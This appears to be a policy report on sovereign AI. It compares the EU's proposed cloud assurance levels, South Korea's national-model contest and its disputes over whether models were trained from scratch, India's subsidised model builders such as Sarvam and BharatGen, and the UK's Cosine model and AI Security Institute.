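Academic definitions of sovereign AI combine several criteria. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines it as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law, with enough autonomy over data, computing, model adaptation and safety controls. It treats independence in each as a matter of degree. Singh and Sengupta's *Sovereign AI* (2025) uses a similar list of data, compute, models and norms. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal from operational sovereignty. For example, a ministry that owns its data centre but can manage it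 only through a foreign vendor's software has legal but not operational sovereignty.

### Which layers a middle power controls

An AI service depends on six layers, and middle powers are in very different positions at each.

| Layer | Position of the middle powers |
|---|---|
| Energy | Some are largely independent. The UAE has its own oil and gas. South Korea imports most of its fuel. |
| Chips | None is independent. South Korea makes memory, Taiwan makes Nvidia's processors and the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines, but each needs the others and American designs. |
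| Cloud | Partly independent. Naver runs large data centres in South Korea, on Nvidia hardware. Europe relies heavily on a few American providers. |
| Data | Independent for public records and archives, but everyone pre-trains on much the same web. |
| Model | France and South Korea, among others, train their own, below the frontier. |
| Application | Any of them can write its own software, but much of it calls a foreign model. |

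*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* argues that a weakness at one layer limits control at every layer above it, so most countries can realistically expect only partial sovereignty. This constraint applies more to a country's next model than to one already running on chips the country owns.

### The seller's interest

Nvidia, which makes its money at the chip layer, has done a great deal to popularise the phrase "sovereign AI". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged governments at a summit in Dubai in February 2024 to build their own. That summer, Nvidia and Naver executives met to discuss the subject (Jie, 2024). In July 2026, Naver announced that it, Nvidia and the investment firm Brookfield would expand South Korea's "sovereign AI factory" from 55 to 200 megawatts (NAVER, 2026). The site runs on Nvidia's platform and will also serve American companies, so it is sovereign mainly in the sense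 that it is in South Korea.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that AI companies helped shape governments' ideas of what sovereignty requires, then learned to sell it as a service that can hide a continuing dependence on American technology.

The criticism is a good reason to distrust the remedy, since chip sellers tend to recommend buying chips, but it doesn't show that the need is imaginary. The Commerce Department would have cut off foreigners in June regardless of what Nvidia had said in Dubai, and the same paper reports that the push in South Korea and Taiwan came partly from how leading foreign models answered politically charged questions. A government can accept the need and still ask whether a few servers and an open-weight model would meet it.

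### The European Commission's four levels

The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), published on 3 June 2026, would give "sovereign" a legal meaning by sorting the cloud services that public bodies buy into four "Union assurance levels". The proposal builds on SecNumCloud, a French certification scheme, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. The table follows the summary in Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

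| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The infrastructure is in the EU |
| 2 | The provider demonstrates independence from third countries |
| 3 | The provider meets criteria for EU ownership, control and personnel |
| 4 | The supply chain is fully transparent and under control, with no third-country interference |

Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that member states would have to assess how sensitive their critical public services are and buy cloud services at the matching level. Providers would go through conformity assessments and audits, and a central repository would list the services that passed, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

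According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, levels 1 and 2, which account for most public-sector demand, would remain open to the large US cloud providers. Chizhik (2026) writes in *CADA* that US-controlled companies would find it practically impossible to qualify for level 3 or above. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, conceded that they would find the top levels very hard to reach while the CLOUD Act is in force. A separate preference for European value could count for at most 15 of 120 points in a tender.

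Level 1 covers only location, so a level 1 service could still have stopped working in June. The higher levels come closer to measuring who can stop a service. In Großwald's summary, none of the four levels depends on who trained the model. A European cloud company could apparently reach level 3 while running a Chinese open-weight model, though the supply-chain requirement might rule that out at level 4. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes the proposal's "open source first" principle for procurement, which would also favour software that a buyer can run without the seller. The Parliament and the Council would have to adopt the act before it bound anyone.

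### Four hard cases

**A Chinese open-weight model on domestic servers** meets the criteria of location and control, but not ownership or origin. The state can train the model further, but it can't see the original training data, and no method can reliably find every hidden behaviour by inspecting weights. Control also depends on the licence. Alibaba released the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL under Apache 2.0, whose grant is irrevocable, so a change of licence would affect only later releases. Using the 72-billion-parameter version requires Alibaba's permission above 100 million monthly users.

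Almost all domestic models are **trained on imported chips**. The South Korean start-up Upstage says on its *Solar Open 2 250B* page that it trained the model for two million chip-hours on Nvidia B200s. If all of that went into one run, it would be about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the assumptions used above for Sarvam's cluster, slightly more than Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Upstage says four H200 chips are enough to run the model, so an embargo would threaten its successors more than the model itself.

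**A domestic developer with foreign investors** can be independent, depending on the investors' rights. A shareholder with 5 per cent and no veto can't withdraw a model, but one with a controlling stake can, unless the state holds its own copy of the weights and a licence to use them. South Korea has yet to decide whether its next programme will accept foreign money.

A domestic model that passes every test of sovereignty may still be a bad choice if it is far weaker than foreign ones. South Korea is about to try such models at scale in "AI for all", a free public service that launches on 15 December, from teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. Each team must use its own models, designed and trained in South Korea, for at least half of the service, and other South Korean companies' models for at least another 30 per cent, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. The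 government won't pay for the part that uses foreign models.

The government said the service reached 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign ones. ITHome compared this claim with the Artificial Analysis index of 2 December, where the main South Korean models scored 8 to 14, against 38 for Amazon's open-weight Ergo and 66 for Claude Fable 5.2. The index leans towards difficult technical work, and the government hasn't published how it measured the 90 per cent. Even so, people with hard problems will probably use another service, and this one will have little effect on the country's dependence.

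### South Korea's contest among national teams

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest in June 2025 to develop a home-grown AI model. Nam (2026) writes in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the aim was to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Fifteen teams applied and the ministry chose five: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It gave them access to Nvidia chips and planned to drop teams at each stage until two were left.

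South Korea's call for proposals required models to be developed domestically from design through pre-training, with no licensing problems over other companies' models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. This excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models, but the call did not explicitly forbid every outside component, as AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026) points out. A week before the first verdict, a ministry official said that there was no global standard for "from scratch" and that the ministry had not set specific criteria.

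On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, the head of a rival start-up, claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). He cited a 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range.

Upstage replied the next day in a live-streamed session for about 70 people from industry and government. It showed its training logs and checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, argued that LayerNorm weights look alike in unrelated models. Digital Today reported that he also said Solar shared only about 41 per cent of its vocabulary with the Chinese model, whereas models from the same family usually share more than 70 per cent. Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing his claim before checking it with others,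 according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

SK Telecom faced a milder accusation, that it had used inference code linked to DeepSeek. Inference code runs a finished model and contains no trained weights, so borrowing it is weak evidence of who trained the model.

The case against Naver was stronger. Its model handled images as well as text, and its vision encoder, which turned images into signals for the language model, came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The encoder's weights were 99.5 per cent similar to Qwen's, which Naver acknowledged using. Naver compared the encoder to an optic nerve attached to a brain it had built itself, and said it could substitute its own encoder. Critics replied that an encoder also determines which visual details matter, and industry sources estimated that the encoder made up about 12 per cent of the model's parameters.

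### The first verdict

On 15 January the ministry announced that it was dropping two teams instead of the planned one. NC AI had the lowest score, and Naver Cloud failed the test of origin. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team must initialise its model's weights and then train them itself, according to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Naver had stated in its technical report that it used existing weights for its video and audio encoders. Experts who read the other teams' reports found that those teams met the requirement, but criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited their sources.

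Ryu also said that outside encoders were common and that the problem was Naver's use of frozen weights without training them further. It was therefore unclear whether a team could import an encoder and then adjust it. His main rule suggests that it could not, but he promised to score future entries by degree of direct training, which suggests a sliding scale. SemiAnalysis reports that the government settled its position on such components only after the teams had submitted their models. The principle was reasonable, but Naver had some grounds to complain about the timing. In June 2026, Naver presented its own vision encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

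The ministry reopened the vacant place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao declined to apply, as Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), and the start-up Motif Technologies took the place.

### The second round, and where the contest stands

On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif, whose model had the best benchmark result. Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, according to Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index, so these scores can't be compared with December's. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points in the ministry's evaluation, with 35 for expert assessment and 25 for users' ratings. The 16-point spread on the index became a gap of at most 4 points between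 the best and worst teams in the benchmark part of the evaluation. Motif did worse on usability, Ryu said in The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

Some people suspected teams of tuning their models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). Motif filed an objection and asked for detailed scores. The ministry answered that it had agreed the criteria with all four teams beforehand (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*). The ministry had said that it wanted both a useful industry and the strongest possible model, and the result fits the first aim better.

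LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are now in the third round, each with about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. The ministry values that support at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months. It will choose two finalists in February 2027. LG opened an interim model, K-EXAONE 2.5, to developers in November and wants frontier-level performance by January. In LG's own tests, the interim model roughly matched DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is one of DeepSeek's lighter models (이, 2026, *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*).

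The government has meanwhile lost confidence that the contest can reach its original goal. In September it reviewed whether to continue the contest, and in October it confirmed a separate frontier programme that starts in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Officials cited Claude Mythos as a sign of how fast the leaders were moving. Ryu said that teams could not keep up with 1,000 chips each and that he hoped private investors would contribute an equal sum. He called it unrealistic to compete with the American giants on equal terms and aimed for a level close to the best Chinese models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

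Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, asks why anyone would use the contest's winners if the frontier programme succeeds. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replies that industry also needs cheaper, specialised models. That may be true, but the contest began with a different purpose.

### What weights and logs can prove

The dispute over Upstage turned on a number that was nearly worthless as evidence. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

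$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Developers usually start every LayerNorm weight at one, and most stay positive. Suppose that the weights in two unrelated models scatter independently around the same mean μ, with standard deviation σ. For long lists the similarity then comes out at about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

which is 96.8 per cent if σ is 18 per cent of μ. So two models with no shared history could easily produce Ko's figure. Most other weights scatter around zero, where the same formula gives a similarity near zero for unrelated models. That is why 99.5 per cent across Naver's encoder was damning. Kim was wrong, though, to say that because the disputed weights were only 0.0004 per cent of Solar, the other 99.9996 per cent were completely different. Ko's comparison had not covered them.

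*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers a better test of whether one model was derived from another. It assumes that the two models are unrelated and generates many equally plausible versions of each model's weights, in effect by shuffling interchangeable units. If the real pair is far more alike than the shuffled pairs, one model probably descends from the other. The test detected derived models even after a simulated adversary had retrained whole layers, and it confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

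Tests for closed models are weaker. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models give the same answers to the same prompts more often than unrelated models would by chance. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for traces of the original model's training data, so the tester needs that data, which developers seldom disclose.

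All these methods compare a suspect model with one possible parent. If they find no match, the model could still derive from a parent that nobody thought to test or whose weights are secret. Examining published weights can therefore reveal copying, but it can't prove that a model was trained from random initial weights.

Training logs can help show whether a model was trained from scratch. A model with random weights assigns almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its loss starts near the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. For Solar's 196,608 tokens that is about 12.2, and a model that starts from someone else's weights normally begins far lower. But the developer writes the logs and could invent them. Saved checkpoints are harder to fake, because an auditor with the data and enough chips could rerun the training between two of them and compare the results. The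 people at Upstage's session saw the records but could not rerun the training.

Even perfect logs would not reveal that a model had learned from a foreign model's answers. A team can start from random weights and do all the training itself, but fill the training data with those answers. Its model would pass the ministry's test of origin, and only an auditor who examined the data would have a good chance of noticing the dependence.

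## India's national models

South Korea's ministry compares finished models and drops the weakest teams. India's government picks teams on the strength of written proposals and then pays part of what they spend on chips. It does this through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years. (A crore is ten million. At late-2026 exchange rates ₹100 crore is about $11 million.)

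### How the mission pays

Computing gets the largest share of the budget, ₹4,563 crore, and foundation models get ₹1,971 crore, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The government has spent far less than these figures suggest. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Indian policy think tank Takshashila Institution, lists ₹19 crore for the financial year 2024–25, a revised estimate of ₹800 crore for 2025–26 (down from a planned ₹2,000 crore) and a budget of ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the ministry spends all of that, the mission will have used less than a fifth of its five-year budget after three years.

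Much of the spending subsidises chip rental. The government has signed up 15 cloud companies to rent chips to approved users at a reduced price. That price averages ₹65 an hour, about a third of the global average, according to Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission*. The companies had more than 45,000 chips on offer by June 2026. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had sanctioned 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects by August. Those hours would keep all the chips busy for only about nine days. The count probably leaves out the big model builders, because Sarvam AI alone had an allocation of 4,096 chips for six months, or about 18 million hours, which is more than the reported total.

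Accounts differ on how much of the cost of a model builder's chips the state pays. An official summary from PIB, the government's press office, puts the share at up to 25 per cent, through a mix of grants and equity. Sarvam's co-founder and chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, says it is 40 per cent. An unnamed source in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* said it was 100 per cent.

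Sarvam's deal fits Kumar's figure. According to veda.ng, a personal site that relays Indian press reports, the subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore, or 40 per cent, of the ₹246.71 crore bill for those 4,096 Nvidia H100s. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts the state's "financial and compute support" for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore. The government therefore seems to count the whole bill as its support, and other official totals may be inflated in the same way.

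The government's subsidy to Sarvam reportedly takes the form of an instrument that must convert into shares. The government has gone further with Soket AI, a smaller start-up with no revenue, by supplying $21 million of a $27 million seed round. That money will convert into equity at a discount when Soket next sells shares at a set price, according to Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI's $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push*. The government had already approved ₹177 crore for Soket in February, and it is unclear whether the two sums overlap.

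### Who received the money

The ministry received more than 500 proposals and chose 12 organisations. Expert committees judged the proposals on technical approach, feasibility and fit with India's languages and industries, and the winners keep the intellectual property. The ministry chose Sarvam first, in April 2025, followed by Soket, Gnani AI and Gan AI. It added eight more in September, including the analytics firm Fractal, the IT company Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a non-profit consortium of nine institutes led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

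The mission has committed ₹2,194 crore (about $236 million) in chips and cash to the twelve LLM builders, according to the business newspaper Mint. BharatGen's grant is ₹1,058.82 crore (about $114 million), nearly half the total if the total includes it. Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* reported a lower figure, ₹988.6 crore, when the government announced the award. BharatGen also had ₹235 crore from the Department of Science and Technology, which approved the money before the mission existed.

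### The models shown in February 2026

Sarvam and BharatGen presented their main models at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Sarvam showed two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, that both cover 22 Indian languages. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. The larger Sarvam model uses about 10 billion, so it takes much less computation to run than its size suggests.

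Sachdeva's *From Proposals to Products* collects Sarvam's benchmark results for its 105B model, which scored 90.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, 98.6 on a set of 500 mathematics problems and 71.7 on the programming test LiveCodeBench v6. On several tests it equalled or beat two open models of similar size from the summer of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, the Chinese model at the centre of the Upstage dispute. The programming result is more informative than the mathematics one, because a score of 98.6 per cent leaves little room to distinguish good models from better ones.

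BharatGen's Param-2 has 17 billion parameters and covers the same 22 languages. The consortium first built a 2.9-billion-parameter model in Hindi and English, then a 7-billion-parameter model in 16 languages. NDTV's *How BharatGen Is Building India's Sovereign AI Future* describes this history at length but gives no benchmark score. BharatGen has tuned versions of its models for Indian law, farming and Ayurveda, India's traditional medicine, and intends them for courts, banks and hospitals that want to run a model on their own machines.

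Some other teams focused on one field. Forbes India reported that Fractal's medical model, Vaidya 2.0, scored above 50 on the hard version of OpenAI's HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but did not say who ran the test. If the result is correct, a small specialised model can beat a frontier model in its own subject, at least until the next frontier release. Soket followed in November with EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model whose core research and development cost $7–8 million, according to an estimate by Soket's founder.

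There is still no thorough independent test of Sarvam's models. The company released an improved version, Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November. A user of X calculated that it averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, against 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. However, Free Press Journal's *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model, Claims Google-Level Performance* notes that, according to Sarvam's documentation, its results come from internal testing. The X user also priced the model at $0.15 per million tokens, a fifth of Google's price. Sarvam charges ₹25 (about $0.27) per million output tokens, so the user's figure either averages in cheaper input tokens or is a mistake.

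Even if the scores hold, Sarvam's model is level with Google's cheapest class of model and well short of Google's best. A compressed copy fits on a single workstation graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a district office could run it without a data centre or an internet connection.

### From Mistral's weights to its own

A year earlier, Sarvam had built its 24-billion-parameter model Sarvam-M, released in May 2025, by further training Mistral Small, a French open-weight model, on Indian-language and reasoning data. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, called its reception "embarrassing" because users had downloaded it only 23 times in two days, while a model by two South Korean students was getting about 200,000 downloads a month. Two days of downloads is a poor measure of quality. But the government had picked Sarvam to build a sovereign model only a month before, and Sarvam-M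 would have failed South Korea's test of origin.

Sarvam then used its subsidised chips to train the 30B and 105B models from scratch. Das publicly changed his mind in 2026 after one of the company's new models compared well with leading ones, according to Outlook Business' *Tokens, Talent and Sarvam AI's Big Fight to Build a Frontier LLM*. The weights are public, so people who doubt that Sarvam trained the models from scratch can compare them with the weights of any model they suspect Sarvam built on.

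Training from scratch let Sarvam change the token vocabulary, which is hard to alter in a finished model. Models trained mostly on English often treat an English word as one token but split a word in an Indian language into several, so the same sentence is slower and more expensive to process in an Indian language. Sarvam gave Indian languages a larger share of the vocabulary.

Sarvam also had to find text to train on. Indian languages made up around 1 per cent of the data the big companies trained on, and much of the best writing exists only in scanned archives and old newspapers. Standard software for reading scanned Gujarati books made about one error per line. Sarvam reduced that to one per ten pages, at a cost of about ₹10 a page.

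### After the June cut-off

The American order of 12 June strengthened the case for building models in India. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) cites Sensor Tower figures showing that Claude had 72 million monthly users in India, up from 13 million in December. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, declared globalisation dead. Anand Mahindra, who chairs one of India's largest industrial groups, told shareholders that India "cannot be only a consumer of intelligence built elsewhere".

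Within days Sarvam announced that it had raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, in a round led by the Indian IT company HCLTech. Investors rarely agree on a round of that size in a week, so the order probably helped the publicity more than the fundraising. Nvidia later took a $75 million stake in Sarvam, which plans to buy or rent a large number of Nvidia chips.

According to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*, the IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, warned in October that proprietary foreign models could learn from Indian data, and called for "a judicious mix" of domestic capability and open-weight models that run inside the country.

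### The trillion-parameter plan

On 30 July Sarvam announced the trillion-parameter model described in the first section and promised it within six months. It would be about ten times the size of Sarvam 105B. The company wants it for coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific reasoning. Its other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, has since added to that list work on biomolecules and industrial 3D printing, which he says small models cannot do.

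Kumar puts the cost of data, compute and research at $150–200 million (Mint, *Sarvam's trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar*, 2026). That is consistent with the earlier rental estimate of $65–108 million for the final run, with the rest going on data and experiments. It is about half of what Sarvam has raised since 2023 and more than 30 times its revenue in the last financial year (₹45.1 crore, or about $5 million). The mission's commitments to all twelve teams would pay for little more than one such model.

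The schedule has already slipped. In August Sarvam had access to about 2,000 of the planned 10,000 Blackwell chips. With that many chips, the 90-day run assumed earlier would take 15 months. In October Kumar said the company was still setting up the cluster, training would take three to four months once it was ready, and the model should be out in February. In late November Sarvam was still working with partners to bring training-grade chips to India. By Kumar's estimate, a run that had not begun by the end of November would finish in March at the earliest, even without delays for faults or testing.

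Sarvam also says the model will cost users a fifth of what global rivals charge, according to Kanchwala in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. Whether that is cheap depends on the rival. OpenAI and Anthropic charge $40 per million output tokens for their best models, and a fifth of that would be $8. Sarvam already sells access to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a lighter Chinese model, for ₹55, or about 60 cents. At $8, Sarvam's model would have to be much better than the Chinese ones to find buyers.

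### Selling Chinese models

That DeepSeek service drew criticism. On 16 November Sarvam launched Token Factory, which runs open-weight models on chips in India and charges by the token. Social media users noticed that six of the listed models were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's, and accused the company of using public subsidies to sell Chinese AI. According to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026), Kumar replied that the subsidised chips had trained Sarvam 105B and that Token Factory runs on chips the company procured privately. The government said it saw no contradiction between building Indian models and selling services based on others.

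The service makes commercial sense. Kumar says there are only two businesses in AI, building models and selling tokens, and that selling tokens has to help pay for building models. The service also shows the demand for Chinese models. Sarvam said in its launch announcement that it was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day through DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sarvam AI Co-founder Clarifies Use of Chinese Models Amid Controversy*. The server reuses earlier work for almost 96 per cent of the prompt tokens, so the service needs much less computing than that many tokens would normally require. But Kumar estimates that all of India uses "a few trillion" tokens a day, so one Chinese model on Sarvam's servers may account for around a tenth of the country's use.

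In the terms used for South Korea, Token Factory gives Indian customers local servers and a good deal of control, but not models of Indian origin. That is enough for many banks and manufacturers.

### Build or adapt

Supporters of adapting foreign models think India should spend its money on putting AI to use. Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, the national identity system, argued in late 2024 that India should leave large models to Silicon Valley and invest in infrastructure and applications. Jibu Elias of the Mozilla Foundation told Mint that India also lacks talent, data, energy and patient investors, and that data centres and language models do not automatically bring sovereignty. Business Standard reported that even the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has said small models for fields such as health and farming would be the preferred focus.

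Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who directs BharatGen, answers that "we can only truly understand AI models when we build them from scratch". He compares a model to a dish that a cook can adjust to someone's health only by knowing the recipe. A team that adapts Qwen or DeepSeek inherits the model's vocabulary and cannot see most of its training data. Building a model also trains people. Sarvam says that about 15 young researchers led the work on its 105B model.

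Training engineers is a good reason to build national models, but it favours modest ones. BharatGen learned a great deal from models of 2.9, 7 and 17 billion parameters, and Soket did so for a few million dollars. Engineers would learn more from a trillion-parameter run, especially about keeping thousands of chips working together, but it is an expensive way to teach them.

Raghavan instead told a conference in November that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence", as it once exported cotton and imported cloth, and risked becoming a digital colony (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). This is a reason to avoid foreign APIs but only a weak one to train a model, since his own company keeps its customers' data in India while running Chinese model weights.

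Others doubt that a few supported firms amount to an industry. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan say the questions about Sarvam's subsidies are legitimate but put more of the blame on a policy that selects champions and neglects the companies around them.

The best argument for the large model is one Kumar made in July, when Financial Express quoted him as saying that maybe "next quarter we will find that Chinese models have become closed". A trillion-parameter Indian model would then be valuable if it were better than the last Chinese model Indian companies had downloaded. In December 2026 that model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is much stronger than anything an Indian developer has released.

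## The United Kingdom's national model and its safety institute

The British government has two ways of gaining influence over AI. It funds start-ups, including the London company Cosine, which is building a model called Lumen Sovereign for British institutions. It also runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests other countries' models, often before their release.

### The fund and the supercomputer

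Press reports on Lumen Sovereign nearly always mention £500 million, which is the size of the government's whole Sovereign AI fund. Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*, for instance, described the project as backed by the £500 million programme, and a reader could easily mistake that figure for the model's budget. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* announced the money as funding for British AI founders generally, which a unit inside government would invest as a venture capital firm does.

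The fund made its first equity investment in Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure. The second went to Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder, David Silver, used to run reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. In November 2026 the fund backed the chip designer Fractile, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). A language model for banks and ministries is therefore one of several investments. The Budget provided a separate £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence.

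Cosine's support is free time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the government paid £225 million for and the University of Bristol operates. It opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 for training. It is mainly for medical, climate and AI safety research, but the fund also gives selected start-ups time on it. The government plans a larger, £750 million machine in Edinburgh, according to *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026).

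The fund offers each start-up up to a million chip-hours. At the $3 to $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that is worth $3 million to $5 million, or less than 1 per cent of the fund. It would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about a week. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40 per cent utilisation, the whole allowance comes to

$$10^{6} \times 3600 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

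That is about a quarter of Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5 and less than a fiftieth of Sarvam's planned run. The government may have given Cosine more since, but it would take many times more to change this comparison much.

### Lumen Sovereign

Cosine, founded in 2023, makes coding agents for defence companies and regulated industries. On 8 June 2026 it announced that BT, BAE Systems, Babcock, Lloyds, NatWest, the London Stock Exchange Group and others would help it design Lumen Sovereign. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK's first sovereign frontier AI model* also lists the drug company Haleon and the Alan Turing Institute. Vodafone Business joined in July.

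These organisations signed memoranda of understanding, which are not contracts (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). The signatories will help define the model's purpose and the security and governance standards it must meet, but the memoranda don't oblige them to buy it.

The intended customers are organisations that cannot send their data to a foreign company. Each would run the model on its own machines, if necessary on a network with no connection to the internet. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) lists the first uses as testing cybersecurity, investigating money-laundering alerts, reviewing legal documents, and doing administrative work in hospitals and clinical trials. Cosine says it has collected training data for more than 30 kinds of work in regulated industries. Its chief executive,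 Alistair Pullen, promises a much lower price than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

It is harder to say whether the model would pass South Korea's test of origin. Tech.eu reported that Cosine would train on its own datasets at every stage and would not adapt an existing open-source model. Cosine writes on its site that it will take a "known-good" mixture-of-experts architecture and "upcycle" it to a larger size before pre-training. Engineers often use "upcycling" to mean copying trained weights from a smaller model into a larger one. If Cosine does that with another company's weights, its model would have the same problem as Naver's, whereas borrowing only the published design is what most developers do. If Cosine keeps the weights private, only its customers will be able to check which it did.

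"Frontier" is Cosine's own description. Tech.eu attributes it to the company, and the coalition's members and the university that hosts the supercomputer have repeated it. No outsider can have measured the model's performance before its release, and given the compute estimate above, Lumen Sovereign is very unlikely to come near Claude Fable 5.2 as a general-purpose model. It could still be good at a few kinds of work, as Fractal's medical model in India reportedly is.

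Cosine aims for its model to reach "deployment readiness" by the end of 2026. In June, NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* described training on Isambard-AI as under way. In late October, techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, which promotes the partnership between Cosine and Telefónica Tech to ministries, still described the model as "being developed". As of early December, Cosine does not appear to have released the model or any test scores.

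If the model is released, its users will have the location and control that the European Commission's proposed rules favour, as well as British ownership. A repeat of the events of June would not stop the model from running, but its successors would still need American chips.

### What AISI gets from American developers

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has about eight times the budget of its US counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report.

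American developers let AISI test models before release and give it restricted models such as Mythos. They do so voluntarily, since no British law obliges a foreign company to hand over a model, and AISI can do little if a company declines. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the standards for access are fragmented and that the labs set them ad hoc.

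The US government's access is also formally voluntary, but it comes first. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*. The order came ten days before the Commerce Department's cut-off and did not bar AISI from anything.

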